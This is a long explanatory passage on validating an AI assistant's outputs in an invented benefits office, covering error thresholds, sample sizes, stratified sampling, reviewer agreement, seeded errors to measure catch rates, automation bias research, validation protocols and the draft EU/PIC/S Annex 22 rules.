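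Lijo's model also shows that underestimating the error rate can lose more time than overestimating it. With the same figures, and a system whose errors are well above the threshold, a worker who believes the error rate is ten times lower than it is loses about 33 minutes per task once the missed errors are counted. A worker who believes it is ten times higher loses about 7 minutes. Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs drafted by another AI system. When told that the drafter erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none. This result comes from one AI model and may not apply to people, but the asymmetry is a good reason to plan reviews around the upper end of the confidence interval rather than the observed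 error rate.

The rule can lead to bad decisions when the catch rate is low. Suppose an expert takes half an hour, at a cost of £15, to check one of the invented office's refusals, and a wrong refusal costs a claimant £2,000. At a 2% error rate and a 60% catch rate, the average review saves £24 and is worth doing. If reviewers catch only one wrong refusal in four, the average review saves £10, and under the rule the office would stop the reviews. But the errors are as harmful as before, so the office should find out why its reviewers miss three out of four.

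While a reviewer reads one file, other claimants wait, and *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay among the drawbacks of a review. Sending people errors that they cannot correct also does little good, so *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) ranks outputs for review by how likely a problem is, how serious it is, and whether a reviewer could fix it.

### Harms without a price

The calculation requires a loss per error, and for many decisions nobody can estimate one honestly. The invented figure of £2,000 leaves out harms such as eviction, worsening illness and the humiliation of being wrongly accused of fraud. Lonkar recommends estimating monetary losses only where there is evidence for them, and otherwise reporting the number of errors at each level of severity.

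The break-even figure is still useful. Lijo reports the price at which a decision would flip and lets readers judge whether the real cost is higher. A manager who cannot put a price on an eviction can probably agree that a wrong refusal is worse than losing $500. If so, the review is worth paying $6 for, and nobody has to settle the exact price. This works less well when the real cost is close to the break-even figure, and it does not settle whether some errors are unacceptable however much money they save. An office may decide that everyone who stands to lose their income is entitled to have someone read their file, whatever the formula gives.

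Serious errors also need their own pass mark. Lonkar proves that however one weights several quality scores, a system can have the better average and still be worse on the score that matters most. For example, a letter-writing assistant could offset a wrong appeal deadline with excellent grammar. He therefore proposes setting separate limits for critical errors and requiring a system to meet all of them. Each added limit gives a good system another chance to fail, so the office should reserve these limits for errors that do real harm.

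### Two thresholds instead of one

With a single pass mark, a system that just misses gets the same result as one that fails badly. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes two thresholds for each measure. The outer threshold is the minimum for any use, and the inner one is the level at which an organisation may expand the use without extra controls. A system that meets only the outer threshold gets conditional approval, with conditions such as more review or a narrower scope, and a deadline for improvement. The organisation compares the unfavourable end of the confidence interval with each threshold. If the interval spans both thresholds, the organisation needs more samples before it can decide.

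The owners of the business process, the model and the risk agree on the thresholds before anyone sees the results. They name the harm each measure relates to and drop any measure that relates to none. They set the outer threshold where the remaining risk would become unacceptable under the current level of review, and the inner threshold where the risk team would accept lighter review. The gap between the two should be at least as wide as the sampling uncertainty. For a measure near 85% and a gap of five percentage points, Ali and colleagues calculate a sample of about 196. With that sample, a system would have to score about five points above the inner threshold to clear it.

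The proposal also sets how thorough the evaluation should be by averaging a rating for the system's autonomy with a rating for the consequences of an error. This repeats a weakness of the risk matrices in the previous section. For example, an assistant that only answers questions but could contribute to the most serious harms gets the second-lowest of four levels of thoroughness.

The evidence for EnterpriseVal comes from a pilot at one global bank. In the most complete of its three trials, people graded drafts of credit memos. The share of factual sentences that the permitted sources did not support was 1.6% for Gemini 2.5 and 3.2% for Llama 4, against thresholds of 10% (outer) and 5% (inner). Both rates were below the inner threshold, but the bank did not record sample sizes, confidence intervals or how often graders agreed, and the graders were not always blind to which system had written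 a draft. If Gemini's 1.6% came from one unsupported sentence in 62, the upper bound would be about 7.4%, and Gemini would get only conditional approval under the proposal's rule. It would pass if the 1.6% came from eight in 500, because the upper bound would then be about 2.9%.

The pilot showed that bank staff could carry out most of the procedure, and writing down the thresholds exposed a pair that someone had entered the wrong way round. It did not test whether two thresholds lead to better decisions than one. Ali and colleagues propose testing the related idea that an organisation later reverses fewer approvals when a system must pass on every measure than when it is judged on a weighted average.

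### Checking more of the doubtful cases

Most of the checks in a simple random sample go to easy cases. Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a set number from each. The office already does this when it samples letters, corrections and refusals separately. Within a class, it can also oversample the cases most likely to be wrong, if it corrects for this afterwards.

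Suppose the invented assistant marks 300 of the week's 1,500 corrections as doubtful and the other 1,200 as confident. The office checks 200 from each group and finds 16 errors among the doubtful ones and one among the confident ones. That is 17 errors in 400 checks, or 4.3%, but this rate is too high because doubtful corrections make up half the sample and only a fifth of the week's total. The office can fix this by weighting each checked correction by the number of corrections it represents, which is 1.5 for a doubtful one (300 ÷ 200) and six for a confident one (1,200 ÷ 200). The estimate is then 16 × 1.5 + 1 × 6 = 30 errors in 1,500, or 2%.

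With these error rates, the 400 checks give about as precise an estimate as 640 checks drawn at random from all corrections. The reviewers also see 16 errors from the doubtful group to learn from, while a random sample of 400 would contain about six of these. But the office must always check the confident group too, because its one error accounts for a fifth of the estimated total. The exact binomial interval does not apply to a weighted total, so the office needs either a method designed for stratified samples or a separate limit for each group.

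*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a more elaborate form of the same idea to models that almost never fail a test, some of them perhaps once in 100,000 questions. The method involves learning which questions are likely to cause failures, testing the models on more of those, and reweighting the results. It requires a test with known answers, which few offices have for their own cases.

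Ali and colleagues recommend a small "stress set" of deliberately difficult cases, with missing documents, contradictory sources and questions that have no answer. Because these cases are not a sample of the normal workload, weighting cannot turn their results into an error rate, and the office should report them separately.

### Numbers for the invented office

The office can now set its own figures. In this example, an expert costs £30 an hour and catches 60% of errors, and a mistake costs £4 in a letter, £120 in a correction and £2,000 in a refusal.

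| | Draft letters | Payment corrections | Refusals and stopped benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cost of one expert check | 2 minutes, £1 | 10 minutes, £5 | 30 minutes, £15 |
| Error rate at which checking everything breaks even | 42% | 6.9% | 1.25% |
| Pass mark (upper bound, 95% confidence) | 10% | 5% for conditional use, 2% for full use | 1% |
| Outputs checked | 103 | 311 | 628 |
| Result needed | At most 5 errors | At most 9 for conditional use, at most 1 for full use | At most 2 errors |
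| Expert time | About 3½ hours | About 52 hours | 314 hours |

The break-even rates are only a starting point. For letters, the break-even error rate is 42%, but that many errors would overwhelm the phone lines and embarrass the office, so the manager sets the limit at 10%. For corrections, a limit of 5% leaves some room for mistakes in the assumed costs but could still mean 75 wrong corrections and £9,000 in losses each week, so the office allows full use only at 2%. A protocol may also require the assistant to do at least as well as the caseworkers did without it.

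If 2% of corrections are wrong, as in the earlier examples, this test has an 89% chance of ending in conditional use. The office could then let the assistant continue while an expert checks every correction marked doubtful.

The test for refusals needs 628 checks because the office wants a strict limit without rejecting a good system too often. A system that gets one refusal in 500 wrong would fail 45% of the time with 299 checks and no errors allowed, but only 13% of the time with 628 checks and two errors allowed. The larger sample is more manageable because experts have to read these files anyway before a claimant loses money, and 628 refusals arrive in just over three weeks. If four in every 200 refusals are wrong, as supposed earlier, the assistant will almost certainly fail.

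Experts would still need to read files after the AI passed. An error rate of 1% means two wrong refusals a week, or about a hundred a year, and each claimant affected depends on an expert noticing the mistake.

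## Checking outputs with expert reviewers

So far, the invented benefits office has assumed that its experts catch 60% of the assistant's errors. An office that has never tested its reviewers does not know what share they catch. That share depends on what the reviewers count as an error, how well they know the rules, and whether they decide a case for themselves before reading the AI's answer.

### Defining an error

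Reviewers need a list of error types to look for and a scale for grading how serious each error is. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol for AI-written discharge documents, sets seven error categories in advance, including factual errors, omissions, contradictions and hallucinations (defined as content that the source documents do not support). In the pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes and evaluated 356 of them. They graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. An office should include that condition, because otherwise a dangerous mistake that somebody caught would count as harmless.

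Omissions deserve particular attention. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked AI-written clinical notes by annotating 12,999 sentences. The hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%. A reviewer cannot find an omission by reading the output alone, so the invented office's experts also have to read the claimant's file. That is why checking a refusal takes them half an hour.

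The grades keep trivial faults out of the error rate. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals over benefits, once counted formatting mistakes as errors, although no court would have reversed a decision over them. According to *Veterans' Benefits*, a 2002 report by the US Government Accountability Office, this made the Board's score understate its accuracy. The invented office could use three grades for refusals: clumsy wording, a correct refusal with a wrong reason, and a refusal of someone who was entitled to the benefit. Only the third would count towards the 1% pass mark. The office would report the second separately, since a claimant who receives a wrong reason may spend her appeal arguing the wrong point.

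### The scoring guide and the reviewers

A scoring guide turns these definitions into instructions. *How to Validate AI Tools* (Sharkov, 2026), a software vendor's guide, gives the example of a tool that writes five training questions about a company procedure. Many sets of questions would be acceptable, so the expected result is only that the questions test the core parts of the procedure. An expert judges each set against that purpose and records the prompt, the output and the reasons for the verdict. For refusals, the invented office's scoring guide might have reviewers check whether the assistant applied the rules in force on the date of the claim, whether the file supports every fact, and whether a missing fact would change the result. A few worked borderline cases would help reviewers more than longer definitions.

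The reviewers should be people who know the current rules and make this kind of decision themselves. Seniority is a weak substitute for that knowledge and practice. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers in which years of experience were only weakly associated with accuracy. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) also considers how long reviewers stay in the role and whose work they review. The invented office should avoid giving reviewers their own old cases or having them report to the manager whose project depends on the outputs passing review.

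### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

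The simplest protection is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. In the hypothetical office, an expert would read the file, write down "refuse" or "pay" with a reason, and only then open the recommendation. A letter has no single right answer, but the expert can still list what it must contain before she reads the draft.

The office should keep that first answer, because people may abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI answer with citations and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician switched to a wrong answer. Physicians kept their correct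 answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the wrong AI answer in its citations, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it.

A single expert's first answer is not a safe reference answer either. In the same data, only one of the two, physician or AI, was right in 219 decisions, and in 171 of those it was the AI. An organisation that treated each physician's first answer as correct would have recorded those 171 physician mistakes as AI errors. These were exam-style questions, which may suit a language model better than a messy benefits file does. Even so, a disagreement between expert and AI should start an inquiry, not automatically count as an AI error.

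The order may matter less in everyday use than in validation. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it was used as a first or second opinion.

### Scoring some outputs twice

If only one expert scores each output, nobody can tell the assistant's errors from the expert's scoring habits, so two experts should independently score some of the outputs. Suppose two experts in the invented office judge the same 100 recommendations to refuse a benefit.

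| | Second expert says right | Second expert says wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First expert says right | 88 | 3 |
| First expert says wrong | 5 | 4 |

They agree on 92 of the 100, which sounds good. But both experts call most recommendations right, so they would often agree even if they paid no attention to the files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

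The first expert says "right" 91% of the time and the second 93%. If they gave their verdicts independently at these rates, both would say "right" in 0.91 × 0.93 = 84.6% of cases and "wrong" in 0.09 × 0.07 = 0.6%. Chance agreement is therefore about 85.3%. Since the observed agreement is 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

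The experts' disagreement affects the error rate, which is 9% according to the first expert and 7% according to the second. The rate is 4% if the office counts only the errors that both experts marked, and 12% if it counts every error that either marked. A larger sample would not narrow this range, because the experts disagree about the right answers. With a pass mark of 1%, the office can't use such scores until it has settled the disputed cases.

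Kappa can be low when errors are rare, even if the experts agree on most cases. If they had disagreed on the same eight cases but agreed that 48 recommendations were right and 44 were wrong, kappa would have been 0.84. A low kappa for a good system may therefore reflect the shortage of errors as much as poor judgement by the experts, so the office should report the whole table alongside it.

To settle the disagreements, the experts first go back to the eight files. If one of them overlooked a document, she corrects her score. If they read the scoring guide differently, the office rewrites the guide and rescores the cases affected by the change. A third expert can decide any remaining disagreements, preferably without knowing who gave which answer or which one matches the AI's. The office should calculate kappa from the experts' scores from before they talked, since agreement after a discussion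 is a poor measure of how clear the guide was.

Some cases may have no settled answer. The GAO noted in 2002 that even the veterans' department accepted that equally competent adjudicators could reach different decisions on the same evidence. The office should list such cases separately. Agreement between two experts also doesn't guarantee that they are right, since both may have learned the same outdated rule.

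Double scoring takes a lot of expert time, so higher-stakes outputs should get more of it. Gosciak and colleagues had two auditors of food-benefit decisions confirm every reference answer. The invented office might double-score only a handful of letters but 100 refusals, which would add 50 hours of expert time.

### What reviewers catch and miss

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, a task much like checking the invented office's letters. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 doctors missed each error and that the average doctor missed two-thirds of them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of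 diabetes, as a stomach bug, and that only five doctors noticed. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance. The study was a small simulation with only four errors, so the catch rate of one-third is a rough estimate. If the invented office's experts did no better, they would need 898 clean checks instead of 299 to show an error rate below 1%.

The experiment by Gosciak and colleagues comes closer to benefits work. Caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 hard questions about food benefits. The researchers showed some of them no suggestions and the others chatbot suggestions, and set the share of correct suggestions beforehand at between 53% and 100%. On average, the suggestions raised accuracy from 49% to 70%. But on questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants, caseworkers got 38% right without help and only about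 18% after seeing the wrong suggestion, which is slightly worse than guessing. On the easy questions in this group, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, so many of the caseworkers evidently knew the answer but gave it up.

The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. Some caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%. The caseworkers cover many programmes and said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work, so specialists in refusals might do better. The near-zero correlation still undermines any plan that relies on caseworkers to notice when the assistant has become unreliable.

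Reviewers trained to question AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations, and those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. Every participant had the training, so the trial did not test whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

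*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much more reassuring result from a trial in which pathologists examined tissue images with and without an AI model's help. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Perhaps a pathologist who can see the tissue can reject a wrong label more easily than a caseworker can reject a plausible sentence about an unfamiliar rule. These results vary too much for an office to assume that its reviewers will catch errors at the rate found in another study.

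### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

An office can measure its own catch rate by planting errors. A colleague who does not review takes outputs that experts have already confirmed as right and puts an error in each, such as by changing an income figure or a date, or deleting the mention of a medical letter. She mixes the altered outputs into the reviewers' normal work, keeps a list of the errors, and removes them before anything reaches a claimant. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers flag.

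It gives a simple correction:

true error rate ≈ error rate found / catch rate

If reviewers find errors in 3% of outputs and catch 60% of the errors planted to test them, the true error rate is about 5%. The office can use this correction to estimate how many errors its reviewers missed, but not to identify which claimants those errors affect.

The formula assumes that every error the reviewers report is real. If they also wrongly flag 1% of the correct outputs, the estimate becomes (3% − 1%) / (60% − 1%), or about 3.4%. This is another reason to have a second expert confirm each flag before counting it.

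The catch rate is also estimated from a sample. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so the true error rate could be from 3.7% to 8.3%, even before allowing for sampling error in the 3% that reviewers found. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 4.3% and 6.0%.

Seeded errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. If they were typos in claimants' names, the catch rate would overstate how well reviewers find real errors. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* lists subtler mistakes that could pass a first read, such as a follow-up date that seems reasonable but ignores a patient's particular risks, a missed link between two conditions, and advice that used to be correct. It argues that these are hard to detect but does not measure how often reviewers miss them. Benefits files have similar errors. The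 best seeds are probably real errors from past cases with the personal details changed. The office should report the catch rate for each kind of error, because reviewers could catch 60% of seeds overall and still miss every error of one kind.

Double scoring gives a rough estimate of how many errors the experts missed, without the need for seeded errors. Suppose a third expert confirms that all twelve recommendations flagged in the kappa example were wrong. The second expert found seven errors, and the first expert independently found four of them, a catch rate of 57%. Since the first expert found nine errors in total, there should be around 9 ÷ 0.57, or 16, errors overall, so both experts missed about four. The real number is probably higher, because two people tend to overlook the same difficult errors.

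### Rare errors, fatigue and time pressure

If the assistant gets 2% of refusals wrong, an expert reads 49 correct recommendations for each wrong one. Biro and colleagues suggest that long runs of good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, since people become more complacent as automation becomes more reliable. Their study did not vary the number of errors, so this remains a hypothesis. Gosciak and colleagues did vary it, and found no significant difference in how often caseworkers followed accurate and inaccurate chatbots. But their participants answered only 45 questions, and most of the other experiments planted errors in 20% to 50% of cases. None of these experiments reproduces a month of files in which almost every recommendation is correct. An office that plants errors to test its reviewers should therefore keep them rare and continue for weeks, or it will measure how well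 reviewers perform when they expect errors.

There is little evidence on fatigue. Caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment answered faster as the test went on, but accuracy fell only slightly among those without suggestions and rose slightly among those with them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in the protocol for a later trial with doctors, name fatigue and pressure to be efficient as likely causes of uncritical acceptance, but the trial was not designed to measure either. More time alone is unlikely to be enough to prevent reviewers from accepting errors. The AI-trained doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, far more than the minute the invented office allows for a payment correction, and the planted errors still misled them.

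The later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, both derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the cues together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. If all the models share a mistake, a green light could also do harm by encouraging the reviewer to accept it.

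Explanations have done less well. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The invented office could try a traffic light for its corrections, but before relying on it, the office should compare how often reviewers catch seeded errors with and without the light.

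### When review produces a score but no better decisions

The largest test of expert review concerns human decisions. For nearly fifteen years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals chose 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct it before the decision went out. Because the selection was random, reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been otherwise alike, so if the reviews removed errors, the courts should have sent back fewer of the reviewed decisions.

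*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found that quality review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, a year in which it raised its output by 62%, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion piece from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. David Ames, who used to run the review office and worked on the study, has called the accuracy figure essentially arbitrary, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*.

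According to the GAO's 2002 report, the court granted the benefit or sent the case back in over half of the appeals it decided. That looks very different from 94%, but the gap alone doesn't prove that the score was false. Veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and if few decisions reach the court, a high failure rate there is compatible with a low one overall. The random comparison is better evidence because it doesn't depend on who appeals.

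Ho and colleagues think the programme's design probably caused the failure, because correcting errors conflicted with meeting the target for "accuracy". Each error a reviewer recorded would lower the accuracy figure the Board reported. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), conclude that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

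The numbers can't be applied to AI outputs, because the Board's attorneys were checking judges, whose legal reasoning they may have hesitated to challenge, and because an appeal court can return a case for reasons that a reviewer could not have foreseen. But a manager who has promised a 1% error rate has a reason to prefer a narrow definition of "error" and lenient reviewers, whether a judge or a language model wrote the draft. Seeded errors offer some protection by exposing lenient reviewers, who will miss them too. The invented office could also select payment corrections for review at random, as the Board did with its cases, and compare how often claimants later succeed in disputing reviewed and unreviewed corrections.

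### What spot checks are good for

Spot checks can reveal kinds of error that nobody had listed, like the outdated payment rates in the invented office's letters. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and could comment freely. Their comments revealed 11 inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries. One summary stated that a doctor had raised a diabetes dose because the patient's condition was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor raised it because the patient had tolerated the lower dose and nobody had repeated the blood test yet. A checklist that covered only whether each event in the summary appeared in the record would have missed this error.

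Experts sometimes sense a fault before they can name it, as OpenAI's testers did with an update to GPT-4o in 2025. The invented office should therefore leave space for comments on every scoring form and give its experts an hour or two a month to read outputs without scoring them. If one of them notices that the assistant invents reasons for real events, the office can add "true event, false reason" to the scoring guide and plant some examples among the outputs to find out how many its reviewers had been missing.

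## Writing the validation protocol

The fictional benefits office has chosen a pass mark and a sample size for refusals, defined what counts as an error, and decided how its experts will score. It now has to write these choices into a validation protocol before testing starts.

### Why the document comes before the test

Suppose the office checks 628 refusals. To pass, the assistant must have an upper bound on its error rate of no more than 1%, which allows two errors in a sample of this size. The experts find four, which puts the upper bound just under 1.5%. Someone may now suggest that 1.5% was always the realistic target, or that two of the four errors were only clumsy wording. Either change would let the assistant pass. Both suggestions might be sincere, but everyone already knows which changes would help the assistant pass. If the office approved the 1% limit and the definition of an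 error beforehand, the assistant has failed, and a different pass mark requires a new protocol and new cases.

The office also has to record failed tests. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing this test. If the office tests it five times on fresh samples, the chance of at least one pass is about 23%. There may be good reasons to test again, such as a corrected prompt, but a director who sees only the successful test can't tell how many attempts came before it.

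Another team should be able to repeat the test from the protocol alone, which takes more detail for an AI system than for a payroll program. In *ARISMA*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) propose a standard for literature reviews that use AI. A review's protocol would need an appendix stating the task, the model and its version, how the team accesses it, the prompt, the type of input, the validation design, the rules for human oversight and for stopping, and how the tool might fail. The team would have to date and justify any later change. Moghaddam and Alipour refined the standard by consulting 21 researchers and information specialists, but they have not tested whether reviews that follow it are more reliable.

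### The parts of a protocol

The FDA's seven steps for drug companies also put the plan before the test. A protocol for an office can follow this order:

1. Intended use and decision class: what the system recommends, who acts on it, and which uses are off limits.
2. Input types and subgroups: the kinds of case the system will receive, including rare ones, and the groups that need separate results.
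3. Definition of an error, with grades of severity and some borderline examples.
4. Test data: where the cases come from, and how the organisation keeps them from the people who adjust the system.
5. Sample size, overall and for each subgroup.
6. Pass mark, with its confidence level.
7. Reviewers: their qualifications, what they see, and how they settle disagreements.
8. Deviations: who records and explains departures from the plan, such as a lost file or a replaced reviewer.
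9. Response to failure: what stops, who decides, and what happens to people whom the errors have already affected.
10. Events that require a new test, such as a new model or a change in the benefit rules.

An office whose protocol doesn't say how to respond if the system fails will have to improvise after it has trained its staff on the new system and perhaps reassigned the people who used to do the work. This part of the protocol is tempting to leave out because nobody starts a project expecting it to fail.

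### What draft Annex 22 requires

Medicine factories have long had to show that their equipment and software work as intended. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a six-page draft from July 2025, applies this requirement to AI. PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectorates, consulted on the draft jointly with the European Commission. The annex would join the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a model that accepts or rejects products on a production line.

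Under the draft, the subject-matter expert not only scores outputs but is also responsible for the description of the intended use and the acceptance criteria, and helps develop the test plan. The description has to cover all the common and rare variations in the input and any likely errors or biases in it. The company has to approve all three documents before testing. In the invented office, an experienced caseworker would know that people in temporary housing often send unusual proof of address, which a software developer might not think to include in the test.

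A clause headed "No decrease" requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company must know how well that process performed. Few offices have this figure. The invented office could ask its experts to reread 300 refusals that caseworkers made without the assistant. If six were wrong, the caseworkers' error rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. An assistant that meets a 1% pass mark would probably be no worse than the caseworkers, though the sample is too small to be sure. If the caseworkers had been wrong only 0.5% of the time, a 1% pass mark would be too lenient under this clause. Matching the old process is only a minimum, and an office whose caseworkers were wrong 10% of the time should still keep its 1% limit.

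The test data must represent the full range of intended uses, with enough cases in each subgroup for adequate statistical confidence. The company needs a process that makes the reference answers very likely to be correct, such as independent checks by several experts, and must justify any case it excludes. PIC/S advises against test data made by generative AI. That advice doesn't rule out the planted errors described in the previous section, because they test the reviewers rather than the model.

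Test cases are independent if nobody has used them to develop the model. The company can collect them after development has finished, or set them aside at the start and keep them from the developers. It also records which data it used for testing, when, and how many times. The number of times matters because a team that adjusts a prompt after every failed test on the same 300 cases will eventually tailor the prompt to those cases. If an organisation is too small to keep testers and developers apart, the draft allows someone who may have seen the test data to work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not.

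The company has to document, investigate and "fully" justify any deviation from the plan, any unused test data and any failure to meet the criteria. The word "justify" leaves a gap, because a determined manager could write a justification for using a system that failed. The invented office should not accept such justifications for its high-stakes class.

The draft also allows a company to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. In return, the company has to describe that person's responsibility in the intended use, and monitor their training and the consistency of their performance as it would for any manual process. Depending on the stakes and the amount of testing, a person may have to review every output. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes this as a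 trade and considers the human side harder, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. The doctors in the previous section missed two-thirds of the errors in AI drafts, which suggests that he is right. An office that skips tests because "a caseworker checks everything" needs to measure how consistently its caseworkers review.

The US regulator, the FDA, has not offered such a trade. In an April 2026 warning letter to a drug manufacturer, it wrote that an authorised person in the firm's quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the questions of how much review is enough and whether a well-validated tool could need less. Until the FDA answers them, quality staff have little reason to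 reduce their reviews, since the FDA could hold them responsible for what they miss.

### The exclusion of generative AI

An assistant like the one in the invented office would not qualify for critical work under the draft. PIC/S limits the annex to models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use them for less critical work if qualified staff are responsible for ensuring the outputs suit their purpose.

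The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many stakeholders opposed a categorical ban and wanted rules based on the risk of each use. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's working group of inspectors, said the drafters would consider this change (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). The rules would then depend less on whether a model is deterministic and more on its impact and how a company can reduce the risk.

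The EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its questions for the experts, listed in the agency's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), included how reliably guardrails can prevent or detect invented data, what evidence would justify relying on them, and how they can stay effective when the model changes. The agency also asked whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient". A benefits office could ask the same question about stopping someone's income.

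Removing the ban would leave practical obstacles. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) argues that several of the draft's other requirements conflict with how language models work. For example, a company can't easily prove that its test cases are independent if it doesn't know what text the supplier trained the model on. Many offices can solve this problem simply by testing on cases that arrive after the model's release, such as newly filed claims, because these can't be in the training data.

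The annex is not yet in force. In February 2026 the EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027. Pharmaceutical Online reported that the annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, so the wording of these clauses may change.

### Testing what a system leaves out

Checking a system's recommendations can't reveal cases where it should have recommended something and did not. Lawyers face this problem in large US lawsuits, where each side may have to search a huge number of files for documents the other side has requested. Software often sorts the files, and the other side never sees the discarded ones. Lawyers therefore use an elusion test, in which they draw a random sample from the discarded documents and count how many are relevant.

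Suppose software discards 90,000 documents. A lawyer reads 1,500 of them, chosen at random, and finds 15 that are relevant. The elusion rate is 15 ÷ 1,500, or 1%, so the software probably missed about 900 relevant documents. If the search found 8,100 relevant documents, its recall is

8,100 / (8,100 + 900) = 90%

The 95% interval for the number of missed documents runs from about 500 to 1,500, which gives a recall between about 85% and 94%.

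A low elusion rate can be misleading when relevant documents are rare. If the search had found only 900 relevant documents, the same 1% elusion rate would mean it had missed half of all the relevant documents in the collection. Tradennick and Pickens, who write about document review, note that proving recall is especially difficult in such collections.

*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois on how the parties in an antitrust case had to search their files, sets out a fuller version of the test. When a party believes it has found substantially all the documents it must produce, it draws three random samples: 500 documents it marked as relevant, 500 that a human reviewer rejected, and 2,000 that the software excluded before anyone read them. It mixes the samples and gives them to an attorney who knows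 the case. The attorney codes each document without knowing which sample it came from or how it was coded before.

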